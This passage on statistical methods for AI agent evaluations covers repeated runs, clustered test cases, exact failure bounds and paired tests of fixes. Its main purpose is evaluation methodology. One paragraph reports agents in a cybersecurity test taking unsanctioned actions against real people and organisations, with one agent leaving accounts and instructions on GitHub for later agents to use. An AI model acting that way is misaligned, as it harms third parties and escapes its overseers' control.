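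They recommend ρ as a measure of an agent's reliability and trust a gain in accuracy only if ρ rises too. That advice is doubtful, because ρ also depends on the questions. An agent that always fails the same tenth of its cases and passes the rest has a ρ of 1, and a mix of very easy and impossible questions raises ρ for almost any agent. On FRAMES, GPT-5 scored 77% with a ρ of 0.50, while GPT-4o with search scored 64% with a ρ of 0.74. GPT-5 was somewhat less consistent from run to run, but its ρ was lower largely because its questions differed less in difficulty, so the lower ρ is not a reason to distrust its higher score.

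Coding agents show a similar pattern. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) describes tests of an agent built on Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model. AI agents wrote the code and analysis for the tests, and a human approved the releases. The unchanged agent ran eight times on each of 128 programming tasks, in two sessions of four runs. It never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35. Variation within tasks made up 34% of the total variance, so ρ was about 0.66.

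The agent solved 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 of 512 in the other, a difference of 1.2 percentage points. Nguyen estimates that a session's score has a standard deviation of about 1.0 point when the same tasks are run again. This estimate is of little use for predicting scores on other tasks. With ρ = 0.66, 512 runs give about as much information as single runs of 172 separate tasks, so the standard error for new tasks would be about 3 points even if all the tasks were independent.

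A task that the agent fails in all eight runs may still be solvable. As Nguyen notes, if the agent solves a task one time in ten, it will fail all eight runs 43% of the time. Two modified versions of the agent made 664 further runs on the 83 unsolved tasks and solved seven of those tasks at least once.

### How much an agent's score moves between runs

The largest study of repeated runs is *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). It collected complete records of 60,000 agent runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. Three models attempted every task ten times in each of two *scaffolds* (the software that gives a model its tools) and at each of two sampling temperatures. Across these 12 configurations, the gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of tasks solved, and the standard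 deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points.

All ten runs used the same 500 tasks, so these figures reflect only chance within tasks. The model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks in one scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs. If all variation came from chance within tasks, the standard deviation would be 2.1 points. The observed variance is about half the variance expected in that case, so ρ is about 0.5, although ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Averaging the ten runs lowers the standard error for these 500 tasks to about 0.5 points, but for new tasks it falls only from 2.1 points to about 1.6.

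Bjarnason and colleagues advise developers to calculate how many runs they need. At a standard deviation of 1.5 points, they calculate nine runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. Those numbers are right for a difference on the same 500 tasks, but detecting an improvement on those tasks doesn't show that it would carry over to others.

Repeated runs are still useful at temperature zero. The model should then always choose its most probable next word, but rounding errors and the way servers group requests cause differences between runs. The standard deviations at this setting ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points, no smaller than before. In one example, two runs produced identical text for 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then one wrote that it would "search" for a piece of code, and the other that it would "check" the source. They searched different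 places, and only one solved the task.

Temperature zero can also change what the test measures. In the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at zero. A developer should therefore test an agent at the settings users will get and accept that results will vary between runs.

### More cases or more runs

For a fixed number of runs, the variance formula always gives a lower variance with more cases and fewer runs of each. Mustahsan and colleagues advise using every available task before repeating any. In their example, 400 runs over 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs over ten tasks. The example assumes a ρ of about 0.83, higher than any value in their results, but with ρ = 0.5 the reduction is still 65%.

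*Position* (2025), which calls for evaluations to rest on a theory of capability, reaches a similar conclusion. It recommends at least three phrasings of each question, so that the error bars can reflect sensitivity to wording, but no repeated sampling of each phrasing. Random variation between runs averages out as the number of questions grows.

This advice treats a new case as no more expensive than a new run. For a hand-written suite that is rarely true, because a person has to write each case and check its grading rule. If a new case costs as much as c runs, the number of runs per case that gives the smallest variance for a fixed budget is

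T = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, three runs per case are best if a new case costs about as much as nine runs, and ten are best if it costs as much as 100 runs. With ρ = 0.77, three runs are best if a new case costs about as much as 30 runs. The developer's three runs per case are therefore reasonable for a suite written by hand. If a language model can write usable cases cheaply, the money would usually be better spent on new cases, provided they really differ from the old ones.

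A developer who wants to estimate ρ needs to run at least some cases more than once. One run per case is enough for the standard error for new cases, which is then √(p(1 − p)/n). But a single run can't show whether a case always fails or fails only occasionally, which a developer looking for the cause of a failure will want to know.

### A bound for one particular case

Repeated runs are the only way to learn how often a particular case fails. The runs of a fixed case are independent as long as nothing carries over between them, so the exact methods from the last section apply with n as the number of runs. Three runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 63% on that case's failure probability, ten give 26%, and it takes 59 to get the bound below 5%.

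Three clean runs therefore provide very little evidence about any single case, even though 120 clean runs provide useful evidence about the suite. If one case reproduces the worst of the eight incidents, the developer may well want to run it 59 times and the rest three times each. The extra runs should count only towards the bound for that case, because pooling them with the others would give that case too much weight in the overall failure rate.

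Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use exact intervals in this way in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* to bound the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They point out that earlier work mostly studied the randomness from choosing a prompt, not the randomness of the model. Their interval is two-sided, so its upper limit is somewhat higher than a one-sided limit, at 71% after three runs with no harmful answers.

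Sampling has another weakness when failures are rare. Until a harmful answer turns up, the lower end of the interval stays at zero, so the samples can't show that the model is capable of one. Nazeri and colleagues instead steer the model's search towards harmful answers and add up the probabilities that the unsteered model gives to the ones they find. Other harmful answers may exist, so the sum is a guaranteed lower bound on the true probability, assuming that the grader is right. A developer still needs an upper bound to claim that failures are rare. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings.

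### Passing once and passing every time

Repeated runs also separate two kinds of success that an average pass rate blends together. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs of a case passes, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k pass, each averaged over the cases. With m runs of a case, of which c passed, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate them by averaging these expressions over the cases:

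pass@k: 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k: C(c, k)/C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formulas consider every possible choice of k runs from the m available. For k = 1, both equal the ordinary pass rate.

DeepSWE-preview had a pass rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 (at least one of five runs succeeds) of 52.9% and a pass^5 (all five succeed) of 15.5%. If every task had been equally difficult, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. The actual figures are much closer together because the agent tends to solve the same tasks each time. For two runs, the link with ρ is exact, since pass^2 equals the square of the pass rate plus σ_b², the variance in pass rate between tasks.

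For unwanted deletions, pass^k is more useful, since a user who gives the agent the same job five times wants it to go well every time. For a dangerous capability, where a "pass" means the model completes a harmful task, pass@k matters more, because an attacker can often try again. A reported value can't be interpreted without k, because pass^k can only fall as k rises and pass@k can only rise.

Both numbers are harder to estimate than the plain average, especially when k is close to the number of runs. With three runs per case, pass^3 gives only one yes-or-no result for each case. Hariri and colleagues ranked 11 models on four sets of competition mathematics problems, with 80 runs per problem. On one set, the ranking by average score settled after about 44 runs on average, and the pass@k ranking after about 70. On two others, the pass@k ranking often didn't settle at all. The comparison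 is somewhat unfair to pass@k, which measures something different from the average scores used for the reference ranking over all 80 runs. Even so, with three runs per case, either measure is only a rough indication.

### Ten attempts at one task

Expensive tests sometimes consist of a single case run several times. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated network task that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model completed the task in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a newer version of that model and 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

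The exact 95% interval for the completion rate is about 7% to 65% after three completions and 26% to 88% after six. The intervals overlap widely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at the task and completed nine of 20 attempts between them, a gap of at least three completions would arise about 37% of the time. These counts alone are weak evidence of improvement, though AISI also reports that the newer version completed a second task that the earlier one couldn't.

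The uncertainty matters for pass@k too. With three completions in ten attempts, the formula gives an estimated 92% chance of at least one completion in five attempts, but the ends of the exact interval correspond to chances of 29% and over 99%. Even a 29% chance would matter to a defender, and the three completions prove that the model can do the task under these conditions.

All of these intervals apply only to that one task, with the tools and computing budget that AISI provided. They can't be extended to other networks, because a single task gives no information about σ_b², however often a model attempts it. AISI cautions that the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results don't show whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. To estimate how fast such capabilities are growing, AISI excludes its two network simulations because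 two are too few, and uses a larger suite of shorter tasks. Its bootstrap for that suite resamples both tasks and runs, so the error bars include variation between tasks as well as variation between runs of the same task.

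## Cases that share a source

The developer in the running example wrote 40 cases from eight incidents, five per incident. The bounds so far assume the cases are independent draws from the target population. But five variations on one incident will often pass or fail together, so the clean result provides less evidence than 40 unrelated cases would. If all five cases from each incident always pass or fail together, the result provides only as much evidence as eight unrelated cases would.

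### How cases come to fail together

Suppose an agent ran a clean-up command and removed files that the user hadn't saved to version control. The developer turns this incident into five test cases by changing the programming language, the file names and the wording of the request. In all five, the outcome depends on whether the agent checks for unsaved work before it cleans up. If a fix makes the agent check, all five cases pass, and the fifth pass adds little evidence to the first four.

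A shared test environment can link cases too. If one set-up makes the files read-only by mistake, no case that uses it can fail. The test author's idea of the fault links cases across the whole suite. An author who thinks of deletion as a delete command may never write a case where the agent destroys a file by moving another one on top of it. In that respect all 40 cases form a single family. Measuring how much the author's view matters would require cases from a second author, because no calculation on the existing results can show it.

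The families can be hard to define. If four of the eight incidents happened in the same code repository, the developer could group the cases by incident or by repository. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), a guide for economists, discusses this choice. Grouping too finely treats related cases as independent, and the resulting false precision gets worse as each group grows. Grouping too coarsely leaves few groups, which makes intervals wide and sometimes unreliable. Two common rules are to use the coarsest feasible grouping, or to calculate the standard error at each level and keep the largest. The second is safer when there are few groups.

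The failure rate in agent tests also depends on what is counted. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI made 122 runs with seven models and catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 16%, but the actions occurred in only 10 runs, so the share of runs that went wrong is 8%. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An exact 95% interval for nine runs in 43 is roughly 10% to 36%. This interval assumes that the runs were independent, but one agent had left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

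### The design effect with families

Each of the developer's 120 runs has two companions that repeat the same case and twelve that belong to the other four cases in its family. Write ρ_case for the correlation between two runs of the same case, which was simply ρ in the last section. Write ρ_family for the correlation between runs of two different cases in a family. With T runs per case and m cases per family, the design effect becomes

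1 + (T − 1)ρ_case + T(m − 1)ρ_family.

The formula sums a run's correlations with itself and with every other run in its family. If some pairs of cases in a family are more alike than others, ρ_family is the average over all pairs. ρ_family is normally smaller than ρ_case, because two runs of the same case share both the case and the family.

If ρ_case = 0.5 and ρ_family = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 1 + 2.4 = 4.4, so the 120 runs count as about 27 independent ones. The 95% upper bound after a clean result is 10.4%, compared with 4.9% if ρ_family were 0. Runs of related cases add more than twice as much to the design effect as repeated runs of the same case because, although they are less correlated, there are six times as many of them. If every run in a family always had the same outcome, the design effect would be 15, the 120 runs would count as eight, and the bound would be 31%.

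The same two correlations give these bounds for other designs:

| Design | Runs | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 families of 5 cases, 1 run each | 40 | 22 | 12.6% |
| 8 families of 5 cases, 3 runs each | 120 | 27 | 10.4% |
| 8 families of 20 cases, 3 runs each | 480 | 36 | 8.0% |
| 8 families, unlimited cases | – | 40 | 7.2% |
| 16 families of 5 cases, 3 runs each | 240 | 55 | 5.3% |
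| 40 families of 1 case, 3 runs each | 120 | 60 | 4.9% |

Quadrupling the number of cases in the same eight families lowers the bound less than doubling the number of families does. The effective sample size can't exceed the number of families divided by ρ_family, a limit of 40 here, however many variations the developer writes.

Adding more families requires more starting points, and the developer has only eight incidents. Other starting points could include a list of every command that can destroy a file, or cases from a colleague who hasn't seen the first 40. These would broaden the evidence but also change the target population, so a bound from the enlarged suite would apply to a mixture of reported and imagined faults.

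### The loss measured on two benchmarks

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, the statistician Guang Qiu measured how much precision a benchmark loses when its problems share sources. One of the two main tests used GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics questions into templates that each produce many variants. Qiu had a small open model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, attempt 20 variants of each of 250 templates, 64 times per variant.

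Qiu then drew 1,000 artificial benchmarks for each of four designs, which differed only in the number of templates. Each benchmark had 100 problems, the same mix of difficulty and 16 attempts per problem. The table gives the standard deviation of the score across draws and the coverage of two kinds of 95% interval, one that treats the problems as independent and one from a bootstrap that resamples whole templates.

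| Templates × variants | Standard deviation | Coverage, independent | Coverage, template bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% |

With ten templates instead of a hundred, the score varied about three and a half times as much. The interval calculated by assuming independence averaged between 13.4 and 13.8 points wide in every design, so in the last row it excluded the true score about half the time. Two versions of a model could differ by ten points on such a benchmark by chance alone.

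The correlation between variants of one template was about 0.74 when scores were averaged over 16 attempts. Scores from single attempts vary more by chance, so their correlation would be lower.

The other test used SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 code repositories. Qiu needed no new runs because 129 suitable sets of results from earlier systems were public. Tasks from one repository had much less in common than variants of a template, with a ρ of about 0.037. Scores on 40 tasks drawn at random had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. Drawing 20 tasks from each of two repositories raised the standard deviation to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks gave about as much precision as 26 random ones.

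Much of that small correlation came from differences in task difficulty. When Qiu adjusted for how often the other systems solved each task, the median ρ fell to 0.012. Choosing repositories with equal probability lowered the average score by three to four points relative to the full benchmark, because it gave small repositories too much weight. A design effect doesn't account for this bias, and neither does any interval built from it.

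The developer's families are probably more like templates than repositories, since the five cases in each are deliberate variations on one event. The cases in a family may still differ more than two arithmetic questions with different numbers do.

### Standard errors from the families themselves

A developer whose suite produces some failures can estimate the effect of families from the results. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, a method from the social sciences. It takes the difference between each result and the overall average, adds these differences up within each family and squares the totals:

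SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² ).

Here s_ic is the result of case i in family c, s̄ is the overall average and n is the number of cases. If the results in a family are unrelated, their differences from s̄ mostly cancel within the family's total, and the formula gives a value close to the ordinary standard error. If they agree, the totals are large and so is the standard error. Miller describes the formula as a "sliding scale" between independent cases and families that each count as one observation.

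The adjustment can be large on real benchmarks. For Anthropic models on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. MGSM has ten versions of each problem, so its ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28, and its 2,500 questions give the same precision as roughly 700 independent ones.

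Suppose, for example, that the developer had run the old version of the agent once on each of the 40 cases and it failed 10. One family had five of the failures, another had three, two had one each, and the other four had none. The ordinary standard error is 6.8 percentage points, and the clustered one is 12.1. The textbook interval for the failure rate, using the clustered standard error, runs from about 1% to 49%.

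Even that interval is too narrow, for two reasons. First, the formula measures the families against their own average, which lies closer to them than the true rate does. With eight equal families, this understates the variance by an eighth on average. Second, the variance estimate is very noisy, and here a single family supplies 60% of it. Statisticians allow for the noise by replacing 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t distribution (2.36 for eight families), but this still assumes the family totals are roughly normally distributed. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that with few clusters these standard errors tend to be too small, "sometimes much too small".

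The *cluster bootstrap*, which modifies the ordinary bootstrap to draw whole families instead of single cases, has a similar problem. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides it in a free Python library. Resampling families is better than resampling single cases, but it can only draw from the families in the suite. In Qiu's SWE-bench test, its coverage was 91% with eight repositories, 82% with four and 53% with two. With one repository, there was nothing to resample and coverage was zero.

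Survey statisticians faced this problem long before language models existed. A health survey may interview many people in each of a few districts and find only a handful with a disease. Graubard and Korn (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, adapted the exact binomial interval to such data and applied it to surveys of HIV and cocaine use. In limited simulations, the adapted interval had better coverage than the bell-curve interval and two other alternatives.

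Ashley, Lee and Barden, in *Confidence Intervals for Proportion Estimates in Complex Samples for Performance Audits*, set out the formula. It replaces n in the Clopper-Pearson interval with

n* = p̂(1 − p̂)/v × (t₁/t₂)²,

where v is the estimated variance of p̂ with the families taken into account. The factor t₁ is the t multiplier for n independent results, and t₂ is the larger multiplier for the actual number of families. For the old agent, the first part of the formula reduces the 40 cases to about 11, and the second reduces them to about eight. The interval then runs from roughly 3% to 65%, compared with 12.7% to 41.2% for 40 independent cases. That is a discouraging result for a suite of 40 cases, but eight incidents can't support much more when the failures are this unevenly spread.

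### A model for the families

The variance formulas above don't assume how failure rates differ between families. A *beta-binomial model* does. It gives each family its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p, and treats the cases within a family as independent at that rate. A second number, d, controls how similar the families are. If d is large, all families have nearly the same rate, and if d is small, most families either almost always fail or almost never do. The correlation between two cases in a family is

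ρ_family = 1/(1 + d).

In the model, extra cases in a family add little because each pass makes a failure in the next case less likely. After k cases in a family have all passed, the next fails with probability dp/(d + k). With p = 10% and d = 1, the first case fails with probability 10%. If it passes, the second fails with probability 5%, and after four passes the fifth fails with probability 2%. The fifth case is therefore unlikely to reveal anything, even though the failure rate in the population is still 10%.

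Bowyer and colleagues used this model to test interval methods on clustered questions. They drew the true accuracy uniformly, as in their simulation of independent questions, and drew d from an exponential distribution with mean 1. For each cluster, they then drew an accuracy and a set of right and wrong answers.

Their Bayesian method fits the same model to the results. It draws many pairs of values for the accuracy and d from the prior, and weights each pair by the probability that it would produce the observed number of correct answers in every cluster. Resampling the pairs by these weights gives a credible interval for the accuracy. Of the methods they compared, only this one had the right coverage across sample sizes. The textbook interval and the one with Miller's clustered standard errors failed on small samples.

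The simulated data again came from the Bayesian method's own prior, which favours that method. The prior also assumes strong clustering. Half of its draws have a ρ above 0.59, and only about one in 8,000 has a ρ below 0.1, so it practically rules out a benchmark as weakly clustered as SWE-bench. A developer who uses the published model on weakly related cases will tend to get intervals that are too wide. A prior for d that also allows weak clustering would fix this.

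Bowyer and colleagues write that they know of no readily available non-Bayesian method tailored to clustered data of this kind. Graubard and Korn's interval is one candidate, and Ashley and colleagues note that several common statistics packages include methods of this type. Graubard and Korn's interval would be a fairer baseline than the textbook interval, at least for suites that produce some failures.

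### When no family fails

Most of these methods break down when there are no failures, as with the new version of the agent. The clustered standard error and the cluster bootstrap give intervals of zero width, as their simpler versions do. Graubard and Korn's n* becomes zero divided by zero, and their method falls back on the full number of results, as if all were independent.

Korn and Graubard pointed out the danger themselves, in a passage that Ashley and colleagues quote. Suppose a population consists of clusters of 100 units, and in 10% of the clusters every unit is positive, while in the rest none is. A survey that samples ten whole clusters has a 35% chance of including no positives. The upper limit calculated from its 1,000 units is then 0.3%, although the true rate is 10%. The developer faces the same risk. If the agent always fails on 10% of the incidents that could arise, there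 is a 43% chance that all eight families pass. Entering n = 120 in the exact formula would then give an upper bound of 2.5%.

Ashley and colleagues at the US Government Accountability Office, whose audits of federal programmes often find no errors in a sample, simulated several sampling designs with 1,000 repetitions for each combination of sample size and error rate. When they sampled unevenly from two groups of records, Graubard and Korn's method sometimes covered the true rate less than 91% of the time. They traced this to samples in which either none or all of the records had errors. Coverage also sometimes fell below 91% when they sampled only a few clusters of records.

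As with repeated runs, the developer can avoid the problem by counting a family as failed if any of its 15 runs fails. Eight clean families then give an exact upper bound of 31.2% on the failure rate, however correlated the runs within a family are. The method assumes only that the eight incidents are an independent sample from the target population.

Any lower bound requires an assumption about ρ_family, which the clean result can't supply. With ρ_case fixed at 0.5, the developer can try several values:

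| ρ_family | Effective sample size | Approximate bound | Bound for any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| 0.1 | 37.5 | 7.7% | 8.8% |
| 0.2 | 27 | 10.4% | 11.8% |
| 0.3 | 21 | 13.0% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 18.1% | 19.5% |

The third column uses the effective sample size in the exact formula. As with repeated runs, this is only an approximation, because two populations of families can have the same failure rate and ρ but different chances of a clean result.

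The comparison is simpler with one run per case and ρ_family = 0.5. The effective sample size is then 13.3, which gives a bound of 20%. The beta-binomial model with the same ρ gives 16%. The beta-binomial bound is the p at which all five cases in a family pass with probability 0.05^(1/8), or 69%, so that all eight families pass completely 5% of the time. Another model, in which some families never fail and the rest share one failure rate, gives 19% and may describe a partial fix better. A clean result can't show which model is right.

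A general inequality provides a bound that doesn't depend on the model. For any count that can't be negative, the probability that it is above zero is at least the square of its mean divided by the mean of its square. Applied to the number of failures in a family, this limits how often families with a given failure rate and design effect can pass completely. With D as the design effect and c = 0.05^(1/8) for eight families, the upper bound on the failure rate is

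D(1 − c) / (D(1 − c) + mTc).

This formula gives the last column of the table. In the example with one run per case, it gives 21%, about five points above the beta-binomial bound, because it doesn't assume a particular distribution. The choice of ρ_family can matter more. In the table, raising it from 0 to 0.5 moves the bound from 5.7% to 19.5%.

A Bayesian model still gives a bound after a clean result, but the bound depends heavily on the prior for d. For eight clean families of five cases with one run each, the model of Bowyer and colleagues gives a 95% upper bound of about 20%. With the same uniform prior on the failure rate, the bound is 7% if the cases are independent and 28% if cases in a family always agree. The clean result slightly favours strong clustering in this model, but this isn't evidence about how similar the cases really are. It happens because the uniform prior gives high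 failure rates as much weight as low ones, and at any given failure rate a run of passes is more likely when there are fewer independent chances to fail.

### Borrowing the correlation from earlier results

Since the clean suite can't supply ρ, it has to be estimated from other results. Qiu tested this approach by using part of the data to estimate ρ and the rest to check the predictions. On SWE-bench, results from ten earlier systems predicted the typical increase in standard deviation for 119 others to within 3%, as long as the design included at least two repositories. Results from three earlier systems did nearly as well. On GSM-Symbolic, estimates based on templates from 15 questions predicted that moving from 100 templates to ten would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, and the measured factor on the other questions was 3.52. These are medians, and the error for a single split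 of the data ranged from −13% to +16%.

Qiu's procedure starts by labeling the source of every case. The developer should first fix the mix of difficulty and subject, because the design-effect formula can't distinguish shared sources from a changing mix. Qiu showed this on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, grouped by subject and level. The groups had a ρ of 0.40, and the formula predicted the extra variation reasonably well. But the extra variation disappeared when every draw had the same mix, so the groups weren't acting as shared sources.

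The next step is to collect per-case results from earlier systems, or from a pilot with several cases from each of at least 15 sources. With only six source questions, the GSM-Symbolic prediction could be 38% too low or 20% too high. The pilot and the later evaluation must not share sources. Qiu first split the templates by difficulty level and later found that most of the pilot's original questions also appeared in the checking data, because each question had templates at several levels. Correcting this hardly changed the results for average scores but lowered the estimated correlation for pass@16 from 0.42 to 0.28.

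The developer can then predict the standard deviation for each possible design and choose one that is precise enough. According to Qiu's predictions, a 100-problem GSM-Symbolic test would meet a target standard deviation of four points with 50 templates and two variants of each, but not with 20 templates and five variants of each. If only 20 templates were available, increasing the variants of each from five to ten would reduce the standard deviation by just 2%.

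For a published benchmark, the prediction must account for the limited number of sources. The simple formula predicted a factor of 2.77 on GSM-Symbolic instead of 3.52. A draw of 100 included much of the pool of templates, so its scores varied less than the formula implies. The eight incidents in the file-deleting agent's suite, however, stand for an open-ended population of possible incidents, so the simple formula is right for that suite.

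After the evaluation, Qiu multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the GSM-Symbolic designs with shared templates, and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench. It worked even for 40 tasks from one repository, where the bootstrap had failed completely. For pass@16, coverage was still only 76% with ten templates, and Qiu advises marking such intervals as uncalibrated. The method doesn't help with a clean result, because the ordinary interval then has zero width, so the developer has to put the borrowed ρ into the bounds above instead.

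The pilot for GSM-Symbolic took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 needed for one evaluation of 100 problems. Such a pilot makes sense only if the developer will use the estimate many times. A team that keeps the results of every earlier version can use those as the pilot, with no new model calls.

It is harder to tell whether the borrowed value applies to the new system. Qiu tested only one model on GSM-Symbolic, and many of the SWE-bench systems share an underlying model. Across the SWE-bench systems, ρ mostly lay between 0.007 and 0.073, a tenfold range on the same tasks. The fix may also have changed the correlation between related cases, as it may for repeated runs. If it resolved seven kinds of incident but not the eighth, the old ρ_family may be too low.

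In the running example, the old agent's results are the obvious source for an estimate of ρ_family, but eight families are too few to estimate it precisely. With the ten failures spread as above, a standard analysis of variance gives an estimate of 0.57. Leaving out the one family in which all five cases failed lowers it to 0.23. With one run per case, those two values give clean-result bounds of 22% and 13%.

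## Testing whether a fix worked

The old version of the agent failed 10 of the 40 cases when run once on each, and the new version passes all 40. This is strong evidence that the change reduced failures on cases like these. If the change had made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur about twice in a thousand tests. The evidence that failures are now rare is much weaker, because the upper bound on the new failure rate is 7.2% even if all 40 cases are independent. An agent that used to delete files in 25% of such cases could therefore still do so in 6%, which would be a large improvement but too high a rate for most people to let it run unsupervised.

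If the old version had instead failed one case and the new version none, the bound would still be 7.2%, but there would be almost no evidence that the change did anything.

### The exact paired test

Both versions ran on the same cases, so the developer can compare them case by case. A *discordant* case is one whose verdict differs before and after the change. It is either repaired (it failed before and passes now) or newly failing. If the change made no difference, a discordant case is equally likely to have flipped in either direction, like a tossed coin. The *exact McNemar test*, which for pass/fail results is the same as the sign test, gives the probability that the coins would fall at least as unevenly as they did. With b repaired cases and c newly failing ones, this probability, the *p-value*, is

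2 × Σ C(b + c, i) / 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ, summed over i from the larger of b and c up to b + c.

The factor of 2 allows for an imbalance in either direction. Ten repaired cases and no new failures give a p-value of 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

Suppose instead that the change repaired seven cases and broke one. Failures would fall from 10 to 4, but the p-value would be 0.07. One more repair would bring it below 0.05. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) works through an example with eight repairs and one new failure among 20 cases, for which the formula gives 0.04.

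| Newly failing cases | Repaired cases needed for significance | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 13 | 0.05 |

The p-value depends only on the cases whose verdict changed. Seven repairs and one new failure give the same p-value in a suite of 40 as in a suite of 4,000, although the failure rate falls by 15 percentage points in the small suite and by 0.15 in the large one. A report therefore needs to give the size of the change alongside the p-value.

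Pairing usually makes a comparison more sensitive, because the same cases tend to be hard for both versions of a system. If the developer had compared 10 failures in 40 with 4 in 40 as separate groups, *Fisher's exact test*, the standard method for that, would have given a p-value of 0.14 instead of 0.07. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured how much pairing reduced the number of questions needed to compare 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. Miller's unpaired formula required more questions than the McNemar test for every pair, by a factor of 1.33 to 5.39, with a median of 2.15. The reduction is smallest when the two models' results are least correlated. It disappears when the new version never fails, because a score that is the same on every case can't correlate with anything.

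### When the repaired cases share a source

The p-value of 0.002 treats the ten repaired cases as ten independent coin flips. This is correct for a claim about these 40 cases, even though they come in families. If the change did nothing, a case's result can differ between its two runs only by chance, and that chance is independent for each run. However, a fault in the test environment, such as a server that was down on the day the old version ran, could flip many cases together.

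A claim about other incidents has to be tested on families, because they are the independent units. The old version's ten failures fell in four families. All four improved and the other four didn't change, so the sign test gives a p-value of 0.125. If the ten failures had come from only two families, the p-value could not have been below 0.5. To reach the 5% level, at least six of the eight families would have to improve and none get worse.

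The sign test counts the family in which all five cases went from failing to passing the same as a family with one repair. A randomisation test also uses the size of each change. It takes the change in each family's failures, reverses the sign of each at random, and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the real one. But four families that changed have only 16 patterns of signs, and two of them are as extreme as the real result, so this p-value can't fall below 0.125 either.

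### The size of effect that a suite can detect

*Power* is the probability that a test gives a significant result when the change has an effect of a stated size. Researchers often aim for 80%. With 40 cases, power depends heavily on how often the old version fails.

The most favourable situation is one in which each case either always fails or always passes, and the change breaks nothing. If the old version fails on 25% of such cases and the change repairs them all, the test on a suite of 40 finds a significant improvement 96% of the time. If the change repairs only half of them, that falls to 38%, and 80% power would require 62 cases. If the old version fails on 5% of cases, even a change that repairs them all produces a significant result only 1.4% of the time, because a suite of 40 rarely contains the six failures needed for significance. Reaching 80% power would then require 157 cases.

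Some cases will also flip from pass to fail by chance, which reduces the test's power. Suppose that ρ, the correlation between runs of the same case, is 0.5 and that the change halves every case's failure probability, from an average of 25% to 12.5%. About 17% of cases will then look repaired and about 5% will look newly broken, and the power of the exact test on 40 cases falls to 27%.

A formula in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a quick estimate of the smallest improvement that a paired test would find 80% of the time. It is about

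2.8 × √(share of discordant cases / n).

The paper uses the formula to explain why a gain of 3.0 points from one technique was stronger evidence than a gain of 3.5 points from another on the same number of questions. The versions with and without the first technique disagreed on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions, so the measured gain was less noisy. The formula relies on the bell curve and is unreliable for very small suites. For 40 cases of which 10% are discordant, it gives a difference of 14 points, but four discordant cases can't produce a difference of more than 10 points or a significant result in the exact test.

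*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfair treatment of different groups, raised its number of paired prompts about refusals from 30 to 50 after a power calculation showed that 30 would detect only flagrant one-sidedness. Even with 50 pairs, it estimates that a three-to-one imbalance is detectable only if about 30 of them (60%) are discordant. The same arithmetic applies to a fix that repairs three cases for every one it breaks. For slices with fewer than 25 pairs, the protocol's software reports an interval and no test.

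### A rise that is not significant

Low power is more dangerous when the question is whether a change did harm. A small suite will often miss a serious rise in failures, so a developer who finds no significant rise may wrongly conclude that the change is safe.

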